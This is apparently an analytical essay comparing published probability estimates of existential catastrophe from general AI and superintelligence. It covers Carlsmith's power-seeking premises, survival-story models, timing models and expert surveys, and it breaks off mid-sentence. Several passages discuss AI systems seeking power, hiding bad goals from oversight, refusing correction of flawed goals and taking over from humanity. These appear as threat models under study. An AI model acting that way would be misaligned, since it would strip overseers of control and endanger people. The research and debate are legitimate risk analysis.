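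Taxes on AI profits could make governments everywhere depend less on their citizens and answer to them less, as oil revenue tends to do. This would require no AI abilities beyond those that had already changed the economy. Replacing the police and the army would also require surveillance and weapons that work reliably without human staff, which many human-level systems with good robots could probably provide. A government with these would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

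Each change makes the others harder to resist. If machines take most jobs, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough. They suggest human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue, but expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignored them would gain an advantage.

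Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would slide into powerlessness without serious opposition. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Societies interpret new technology, quarrel over it and organise against it, often before it has had its full effect. He uses the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that people could cause because they expect advanced AI.

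Jedlička is probably right that the slide wouldn't be smooth, but it is less clear that opposition would succeed. Strikes hurt employers who need workers, and tax revolts hurt governments that need taxpayers. Both are most effective early on, when life may still be improving and few people see a reason to use them. His historical examples, such as the growth of modern weapons industries, also come from periods when every new technology still needed people to run it. A violent struggle over AI could also end badly in ways that the gradual scenarios leave out.

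People might lose their influence without going extinct. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but no longer direct the economy or the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and lists the AI's competence as "variable". Kulveit and colleagues think such a process could plausibly end in extinction. In 2024 the researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, put the chance of extinction by this general route at 50%, on top of other risks. He thought the last survivors would most likely die between 2040 and 2050, from causes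 such as pollution, resource depletion or war.

The last step, extinction, requires much more than the earlier ones. Machines would have to keep an entire industrial economy running without human help, and take or ruin the land of people who could grow food without wages, votes or a functioning market. A growing machine economy might do that through pollution alone, even unintentionally. But people can become permanently powerless long before this point, and the process could stop there in many ways. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore supports a high estimate of existential catastrophe more strongly than a high estimate of extinction.

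### Deliberate misuse

People may also use AI to kill one another. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define misuse as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, so the system may be working exactly as designed. They fear that one determined person with AI help could do what once took a team of experts and a lot of money, such as designing a new pathogen or attacking a country's infrastructure. A specialised biology program might be enough to design the pathogen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people could do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

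Even severe harm can fall far short of extinction. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of humanity and allow recovery. Their example, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed 50–100 million people, or 3–6% of the world's population at the time. A weapon that killed 99% of the people alive today would be far worse than anything in history but would still leave about 80 million survivors.

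Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. People live far apart and in very different conditions. Suppose a hundred communities had cut themselves off from an epidemic, and each still had a 95% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all hundred would die out is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. That chance could be much higher if one cause reached all of them in the same way. Even so, an attacker who could kill nearly everyone might have only a small chance of causing extinction.

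Few attackers would want to kill everyone. Governments and most terrorists hope to gain something for people on their own side, who would have to survive to enjoy it. A few groups or individuals might want everyone dead, and a state might build a terrible weapon as a deterrent and release it by accident. Even then, a weapon such as a pathogen could not search for the communities it missed. AI systems trying to eliminate humanity could search for years and adapt when survivors hid, and superintelligent systems would do this better than human-level ones. The main reason to expect more survivors from misuse than from a hostile takeover is that, after misuse, there would probably be no capable agent still trying to kill them.

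A disaster might instead start a decline that ends in extinction generations later. Grey and Segerie cite research that treats a collapse without recovery as possible but extremely unlikely. Misuse could more plausibly become existential if a ruler used loyal AI police and soldiers to establish a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Most people might still survive under such a tyranny.

### Superintelligence as protection

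Superintelligence could also save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to a dangerous operation for a patient whose heart disease will eventually kill him, and objects to the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. A well-aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, and might help governments avoid wars and defend against new bioweapons.

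Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives and goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy when

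(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97.1%.

The 97% is the highest risk worth taking under these assumptions, not Bostrom's estimate of the actual risk. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. A table in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the limit at 33.3% if success adds only 20 years of life, or 66.7% if life also becomes twice as good.

A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets safety research remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. These are some of the delays that maximise life expectancy:

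| Share of remaining risk removed per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

His formula implies a simple rule. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

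(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk per year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower the chance of disaster by almost two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die while they waited, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel. People who cared only about their own life expectancy would therefore accept an almost one-in-five risk of human extinction.

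People who value later years less would accept less risk. If a year of life loses 3% of its value for every year that people must wait for it, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%, assuming no safety progress and no improvement in the quality of life. Bostrom also considers models in which safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. In these models, the best choice is often to advance quickly to general AI, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving the work into secret military programmes. A long pause would also be more dangerous if AI just short of this level could spread bioweapons or set off a war, which he thinks is possible.

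Critics have attacked the premises more than the arithmetic. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's model implies that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have fewer years to lose, but people like Haggstrom may hold quite different views of the danger, or of what they owe to others, from those built into the model. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader questioned why the person-affecting view was so central. Someone who appears to be Bostrom conceded in reply that he would not defend it as the correct view.

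Bostrom thinks it might also make sense to wait as long as 50 years for safer AI if people became confident that medical research outside AI would soon slow ageing by 90%. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if general AI is decades away, but he gives no probability for it. He draws no policy conclusions from the models alone, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

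Those interests matter a great deal because a choice that extends the lives of people now alive can endanger the species. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. In Bostrom's simple model, launching it raises the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,120, even with that risk. Without a launch, everyone now alive would die within about a century, but their descendants could carry on.

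If the goal is the survival of the species, other extinction threats are a reason to hurry, but ordinary deaths are not. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. If those dangers carry a yearly extinction risk *h*, and a successful launch would end them, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to *h* / (*h* + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which research reduces the AI risk. If *h* is 0.1%, an invented figure, and research again removes 10% of the AI risk each year, humanity should wait until that risk is about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, this would take roughly 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in the model that counts only the lives of existing people. If *h* is 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises to about 4.5%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of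 a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish decision-makers would accept more.

### Which estimate each argument changes

Karnofsky's argument raises the estimated risk from general AI because it weakens the main reason for thinking that human-level systems could not defeat humanity. Someone who accepts his entire calculation can still raise the estimate only slightly if they think the copies would rarely share a hostile aim. Misuse also raises the estimated risk from general AI, but mainly the risk of disasters that leave survivors. Neither argument makes superintelligence safer, since developers could also copy superintelligent systems and people could misuse them.

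How much gradual disempowerment changes the estimate depends mostly on whether it counts all existential catastrophes or only extinction. The forecaster with the invented figures gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe in a future with general AI but no superintelligence. Suppose half of that was extinction. After reading *Gradual Disempowerment*, she adds 20 percentage points for a permanent loss of influence, and she thinks a tenth of that would end in extinction. Her chance of existential catastrophe rises from 5% to 25%, but her chance of human survival falls only from 97.5% to 95.5%. She might also have to raise her estimate of the risk with superintelligence, because more capable machines could displace people even faster.

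A good superintelligence could reduce the danger from AI by protecting people from other AI systems and from those who misuse them. Protection from asteroids or natural pandemics would not lower the estimates, which cover only AI. Longer lives would affect whether the risk is worth taking, but not the probability that superintelligence causes extinction.

The two estimates could most plausibly reverse if superintelligence protected people from other risks. If general AI without superintelligence carried a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, the risk over a century would be about 9.5%. A superintelligence that brought a one-time 5% risk and then ended all the others would be safer. But for someone who put the risk from superintelligence at 50%, it would be safer only if general AI carried a yearly risk of more than about 0.7% throughout the century.

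## Models that break the risk into steps

A single percentage for the danger of AI combines the chance that somebody builds a dangerous machine with the chance that the machine then causes a catastrophe. Some researchers publish the probability they assign to each step. A reader can then assume that one step has happened, drop its probability from the calculation, and see what risk the researcher's other numbers imply.

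### Six premises about 2070

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

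An APS system need not be superintelligent or even a general AI. A system that was better than every human at hacking and persuasion but hopeless at physics could qualify. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, and he warns that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. His estimate therefore covers systems ranging from some that fall short of general AI to superintelligence.

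His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last two columns come from multiplying his figures.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far are true | Risk of catastrophe if they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
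| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | |

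The product of all six probabilities is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. If we assume that APS systems are feasible, we can drop the first premise and multiply the other five, which gives 7.9%. This estimate still only covers the period up to 2070, so it includes futures in which the systems become feasible in 2069 and have almost no time to do harm. Carlsmith notes that his estimate would be higher if he used a later date or assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist.

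The table also shows why Carlsmith puts the chance of avoiding this catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 95%. Of those 95 percentage points, 35 come from futures in which APS systems are not feasible, and another 13 from futures in which nobody has a strong reason to build them. About half of his apparent optimism is therefore a forecast about technology and markets. The largest part of the rest, 31 points, comes from futures in which the third premise is false. Carlsmith thinks it might not be very hard to remove dangerous tendencies in training, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many of those that remain.

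Carlsmith gives no separate figure for superintelligence, but a reader can estimate one by adjusting the premises it would affect. The argument from power bears mainly on the fifth premise, because people would find it harder to contain a superintelligent system after the first trillion dollars of damage. If that premise alone rose from 40% to 90%, the risk given feasible systems would rise from 7.9% to 17.8%. The argument from supervision bears on the third premise. If that also rose from 40% to 60%, the risk would be 26.7%. The 90% and the 60% are invented, but anyone who claims that superintelligence is several times as dangerous as Carlsmith's systems has to explain which of these premises it makes more likely.

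In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10%. Earlier arrival can't fully explain the change, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the original figure only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to disaster that the six premises leave out. His original estimate was imprecise, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for each premise. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what was on his mind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%. He later preferred about 4% because he decided he had underestimated the fourth premise.

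None of these figures is a probability of extinction, since permanently disempowered people might still be alive. Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out the risk that people use obedient AI to kill or oppress others, so it is lower than his estimate of the overall risk from AI would be.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive, rather than steps toward its destruction. In the first, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the fourth, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Humanity needs each story only if the previous ones fail, and is destroyed if all four fail.

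If each of the four stories has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If AI does become extremely powerful, the first two stories have failed and only two remain, so the probability of doom is 25%. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the overall figure for several imaginary characters, and the other two columns follow from the same assumptions.

| Character | Chance that AI becomes extremely powerful | Doom overall | Doom if AI becomes extremely powerful |
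|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (90% for every story) | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist (50% for every story) | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |
| "Alignment fan" (10%, 20%, 50%, 40%) | 72% | 21.6% | 30% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" (5%, 30%, 20%, 10%) | 66.5% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist (10% for every story) | 81% | 66% | 81% |

The moderate optimist's and the alignment fan's overall figures differ by more than a factor of three, but the two nearly agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be and disagree mostly about whether anyone will build it. The pessimist's overall figure is close to the figure that assumes powerful AI is built, because the pessimist doubts that either technical obstacles or a ban will prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, for a resulting range of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end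 looks like a mistake, since 0.75⁴ is about 32%.

They think the strong optimist's position is unreasonable and argue that the probability of doom is at least about 5%. In their calculation, someone gives the first two stories a combined chance of at most 80%, leaving at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk under 5%, this person would have to be at least 75% confident that humanity survives such AI, either because its goals are harmless or because people can control it. Whether 75% is too confident depends on how well the two later stories stand up to objections.

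The time frame makes those objections more serious. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, long enough for small yearly risks to add up. A 0.1% risk every year comes to about 5% over fifty years and about 63% over a thousand. They expect every safeguard to have some weak point, such as a human supervisor who misses something. They also expect periods when AI's abilities advance faster than the methods for controlling them. Carlsmith's 7.9% estimate covers only the years to 2070, so the gap between it and their 25% doesn't show that they consider AI three times as dangerous. Their definition of doom also differs from his. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of the power to make meaningful choices, but leaves out a future in which AI rules while people remain fairly free in their private lives.

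Cappelen and colleagues call an AI "extremely powerful" if it has whatever abilities it would need to threaten human survival. It need not be superintelligent, since they think millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might be enough. An estimate for general AI would therefore have to include how likely it is to reach that level of power. Someone estimating survival under superintelligence can start from the last two stories, but should ask whether alignment and control are as likely to succeed with a superintelligent system as with millions of human-level ones.

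### Moving between general AI and superintelligence

These models define their machines by what they could do to people, so neither gives separate figures for general AI and superintelligence. A simple formula connects the two. Let *q* be the chance that general AI leads to superintelligence within the period that the estimate covers. Then

risk given general AI = *q* × (risk given superintelligence) + (1 − *q*) × (risk given general AI without superintelligence).

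The forecaster with three invented futures used this rule, with a *q* of two thirds, to get her estimate of 28.3%. Suppose instead that the risk is 50% with superintelligence and 5% without it.

| *q* | Risk given general AI | How far this falls below the risk given superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 40.5 points |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 22.5 points |
| 0.9 | 45.5% | 4.5 points |

Two people could agree about how dangerous each kind of machine is and still report an "AGI risk" of 9.5% and 45.5% respectively, because they disagree about how likely general AI is to lead to superintelligence. Surveys of how soon researchers expect superintelligence to follow human-level machines are therefore relevant to risk estimates, even when they include no questions about risk. A person may also think that general AI is unlikely to lead to superintelligence within five years but almost certain to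 do so within fifty, so the gap between their risk estimates for general AI and superintelligence shrinks as the period gets longer.

The formula can also be used to calculate the risk given superintelligence from the other estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk from general AI at 20% and the risk without superintelligence at 5%. If *q*, the chance that general AI leads to superintelligence, is 0.9, the risk given superintelligence must be 21.7%. If *q* is 0.5, it must be 35%, and if *q* is 0.2, it must be 80%. If *q* is 0.1, it would have to be 155%, which is impossible. Anyone who holds both estimates must therefore put *q* at about 16% or higher.

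If a company races toward superintelligence and one of its human-level systems kills everyone before it succeeds, that future still counts as one without superintelligence. A forecaster who thinks the race itself is deadly should therefore raise the risk in the second part of the formula and lower *q*.

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss a similar division of existential outcomes into those that involve a specified AI catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. They point out that anyone who omits the second group must explicitly assume that its probability is zero.

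In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) assume that AI poses no existential risk unless "transformative AI" arrives and takes over the important decisions. Such a system could do every economically valuable task better than humans. They consider this a somewhat higher bar than general AI, and think the system might improve itself until it was decidedly superhuman. They acknowledge elsewhere that accidents and misuse would add to the total risk.

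Their model has four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), it takes over (*p*₂), and its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p*₃). If its goals are good at first, they may still turn out to be flawed later, and *p*₄ is the chance that the system won't let them be corrected. The two routes to disaster add up to

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Dividing the total by *p*₁ gives the risk if transformative AI arrives. Two of their illustrative scenarios show that the total alone doesn't determine this risk. In one, all four probabilities are 50%, so the total is about 19% and the risk given transformative AI is 37.5%. In the other, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are 30%, *p*₄ is 50% and transformative AI is certain to arrive, so the total and the risk given transformative AI are both about 20%.

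Growiec and Prettner chose values like these to match the totals that well-known people have given in public. They warn against attributing the individual values to those people because, to their knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts for the four probabilities. Many sets of values would fit any one total, so nobody can work out a person's view of each step from their published total.

### The date of arrival

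Estimates for the same kind of machine can also differ because they assume different dates for its creation. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, separates the chance that somebody creates superintelligence this century from the chance that an existential catastrophe follows. For the whole century, he accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI. But he estimates that the risk would have been 50% if somebody had created superintelligence in 2022, the year he was writing.

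Most of the gap between 10% and 50% comes from assuming that superintelligence arrives at once, before researchers have had decades to learn how to align it. McAleese considers Ord's 10% reasonable if superintelligence is very likely to arrive this century. If "very likely" means 80%, the risk given its arrival is 12.5%, which is not much higher. He reasons that the risk might have been 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment research, and that it should be below 90% but above Ord's 10% after the limited amount done by 2022.

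He then guesses that each further year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so that it would take about fifty years to bring the risk close to zero. By this rule, superintelligence would carry a risk of 42% if it arrived in 2030, 22% in 2050 and 2% in 2070. Someone who thought these were the only possible dates, and equally likely, would put the overall risk from superintelligence at 22%, but the risk from superintelligence that arrives by 2030 at 42%.

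McAleese uses a straight line for convenience and calls both numbers very uncertain. Research might slow down after the easy discoveries, or speed up as more people join the field. Work done shortly before superintelligence arrives may also be worth more, because researchers will then be studying systems similar to it. McAleese needed only rough magnitudes because he was comparing the risk from AI with the risks from asteroids, wars and other technologies. Most reasons to think an early superintelligence would be more dangerous than a late one also apply to general AI. Comparing superintelligence in 2030 with general AI in 2060 would therefore mix the effect of greater ability with the effect of thirty more years of research.

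### Comparisons with the past

All these probabilities come from judgement. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to estimate the risk from history, using how often disaster followed events that resemble the arrival of superhuman general AI. Different comparisons give very different results. Depending on how he combines them, the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

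His comparison with the rise of more intelligent species is the closest to the usual argument about superintelligence. About half of the species of very large animals went extinct after humans arrived. Other clever animals have not caused such losses, so he also divides this 50% by the number of great ape species (eight) and by the number of primate species (about 450), which gives roughly 6% and 0.1%. After he weights these and other estimates, including the effects of invasive mammals on island birds, his average is 6.69% over fifty years. A comparison with the accidents that AI systems had caused so far gives an average of only about 0.07%.

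The first figure is more than ninety times the second. Which one a person starts from depends largely on whether they picture a new dominant species (near 7%) or a more capable version of existing software (near 0.07%). We can't tell from history which picture is right. The second figure is also very weak, since Freitas-Groff had to extrapolate from ordinary incidents to one that kills eight billion people, and he describes the fit as tenuous and poor.

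He describes the results as probabilities for 2070, but he calculates them for the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears. They are therefore closer to estimates conditional on such AI appearing, and anyone who doubts that it will arrive soon should lower them before using them as forecasts. He also estimates that AI would come to control, on average, about 16% to 26% of humanity's resources, far above his averages for extinction. He expects the full existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two. He intends all these numbers as starting points to be adjusted in light of other arguments.

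### Long chains and linked steps

Soon after Carlsmith published his estimate, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that it was too low. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented the work, he pointed out that a 5% risk of disaster by 2070 means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed to him far too confident. About half of that confidence comes from the first two premises, as the table of premises shows. Someone who expects APS systems well before 2070 and strong demand for them should reject the 95% figure, but may still accept Carlsmith's view of the later steps.

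A more general complaint is that long chains of steps push estimates of risk down. People rarely like to call a step nearly certain, so every added step lowers the total. Six steps at 70% each give 11.8%, while ten give 2.8%, even if the last four only spell out what the first six already implied. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that Carlsmith's framing, which is about avoiding a catastrophe, may have this bias. The review proposes asking instead how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that required five achievements, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, humanity would have a 33% chance of managing all five. Under this framing, the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities would make the future look worse. Nate Soares has similarly argued that it may be more natural to think of many separate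 routes to disaster than of one long chain.

*AI Survival Stories* has the same problem, although it starts from ways to survive. Doom still requires every story to fail, so adding a fifth story with the same 50% chance as the others would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. The lower figure is correct if the fifth story describes a new way to survive, but wrong if it only repeats part of the other four.

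Replying to Bensinger in the comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that multi-step arguments carry this danger, but said that leaving a claim undivided can obscure how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He didn't claim that its agreement with his six-premise estimate proved much, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would be to give the long and short versions to separate groups of people who had seen neither.

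Carlsmith also concedes that disaster could occur even if some of his premises are false, since systems that fall short of APS might seek power too. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking disasters that don't fit his argument. In Cappelen and colleagues' model, unlisted ways to survive would lower the risk. They mention a few odd ones, including hostile AI systems that hold one another in check forever, and leave room for others.

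A model can also go wrong by treating linked steps as independent. Suppose that powerful AI exists, that it has a 50% chance of having good goals, that oversight has a 50% chance of working, and that doom follows only if both safeguards fail. If the two are independent, the risk of doom is 25%. But systems with bad goals might hide them and resist control, so oversight could fail most often when people need it. Suppose it works in 80% of the cases in which the AI has good goals and in only 20% of the others. Its overall chance of working is still 50%, but the risk of doom is 40%.

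Multiplying the probabilities works even when the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier outcomes into account, as both Carlsmith and Cappelen and colleagues require. The difficulty is in imagining those outcomes. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world in which companies have already used dangerous systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world have probably ignored many warnings. A reader who instead pictures today's institutions responding at their best will give too low a probability, which makes the overall estimate too low as well.

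### What an early arrival reveals

Similar reasoning applies to estimates "given superintelligence". If superintelligence arrived early, that would be evidence about both the machine and the world that built it. Developers in that world probably spent heavily and raced each other under little regulation. Growiec and Prettner think that short timelines and competition in the industry reduce the chances of alignment, and Carlsmith expects a rapid rise in AI abilities to leave less time for correcting failures.

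An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be hurried or careful, and nobody knows which.

| | Hurried world | Careful world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence by 2040 | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it arrives | 60% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 10% | 2% |

If superintelligence arrives by 2040, there is an 80% chance that the world is hurried, and the risk is 52%. If it doesn't arrive, there is an 80% chance that the world is careful, and the risk is 3.6%. The two estimates differ by about 48 percentage points, but superintelligence itself adds an average of 34, with 50 in the hurried world and 18 in the careful one. The other 14 points arise because its arrival is evidence that the world is hurried, and they would remain even if everyone agreed on how much risk superintelligence adds in each world.

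The 52% is the right forecast for someone who learns only that superintelligence has arrived, and it works in the formula with *q*. But it would mislead someone using it to decide whether to build superintelligence, because building it would not turn a careful world into a hurried one. Conversely, if governments allowed superintelligence only after strong evidence that it was safe, its arrival would be a sign of care, and the estimate given superintelligence would understate the danger of building it under worse conditions.

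Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a note that people choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom given that strategy more than the overall probability. In the invented example, a government that could make the whole industry careful should use the 20% estimate, while a company about to finish its system after a reckless race should use the 60% estimate.

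## What surveys and forecasting panels found

Carlsmith and McAleese put their own probabilities into their models. Surveys and forecasting panels gather such judgements from dozens or thousands of people, so one person's mood affects the result less, but none of those people has seen the event they are estimating. Such surveys date back at least to the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, as Müller and Bostrom recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Asked about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

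The ideal way to learn whether people consider superintelligence more dangerous than general AI is to ask the same people about both, using the same outcome and deadline. Most surveys cover only one of the two, or AI as a whole, and their thresholds for a catastrophe differ widely.

### An early survey that asked about superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the chance that machine intelligence "that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within 2 years and within 30 years. That description is close to the standard definition of superintelligence. The median estimates were 10% for 2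 years and 75% for 30 years.

For the question about outcomes, respondents also had to assume HLMI, but not superintelligence. They divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Someone who thought superintelligence had an even chance of following HLMI would have averaged over futures with it and futures without it. The answers are therefore estimates of the risk given general AI. The paper nevertheless prints the question under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", and the abstract presents the answers as the odds that a move to superintelligence turns out badly.

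The respondents came from four groups, which gave very different answers.

| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Existential catastrophe given HLMI (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
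| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

People at the general-AI conferences put the risk three times as high as the most-cited authors did, but they were much more confident that superintelligence would follow. If we make the crude assumption that all the risk came from superintelligence arriving within 30 years, we can divide each group's risk by its chance of such an arrival. This gives 27% for the conference-goers and 16% for the most-cited authors, a less than twofold gap. The calculation mixes means with medians and treats each group as one person, so it can only suggest that the groups disagreed partly about whether superintelligence would follow HLMI, and not just about how dangerous it would be.

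The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. Two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these were the more worried groups. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the mean to 14%, and counting only the two technical groups would lower it to about 7%. Some sceptics also refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, replied that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and the questionnaire a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies. These showed no sign that the majority who had not replied expected HLMI later, but three people are far too few to settle the matter, and the comparison covered only when people expected HLMI.

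The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it took place a decade before ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the paper appeared only in September 2026, so the answers predate the models and incidents of the past year and a half.

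One question in the AI Impacts survey resembles Müller and Bostrom's. It assumes HLMI and offers five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". But its definition of HLMI is much more demanding. Machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to an account of the latest round by Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business site. Such a machine would outdo the best human worker at everything, though perhaps only slightly, while Müller and Bostrom's machine had to match a typical person in most jobs. Both surveys report risks "given HLMI", but HLMI as AI Impacts defines it is close to the minimum for superintelligence.

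The median researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The surveys had no question about how dangerous superintelligence would be, but the 2016 round included questions about the path to it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably right, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it was probably wrong. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. Many of these researchers may therefore have expected machines to stay at the HLMI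 level for a long time, in which case their 5% estimate would cover that period as well as whatever came later.

AI Impacts asks about extinction in another way too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* prints three wordings, of which each respondent receives one at random:

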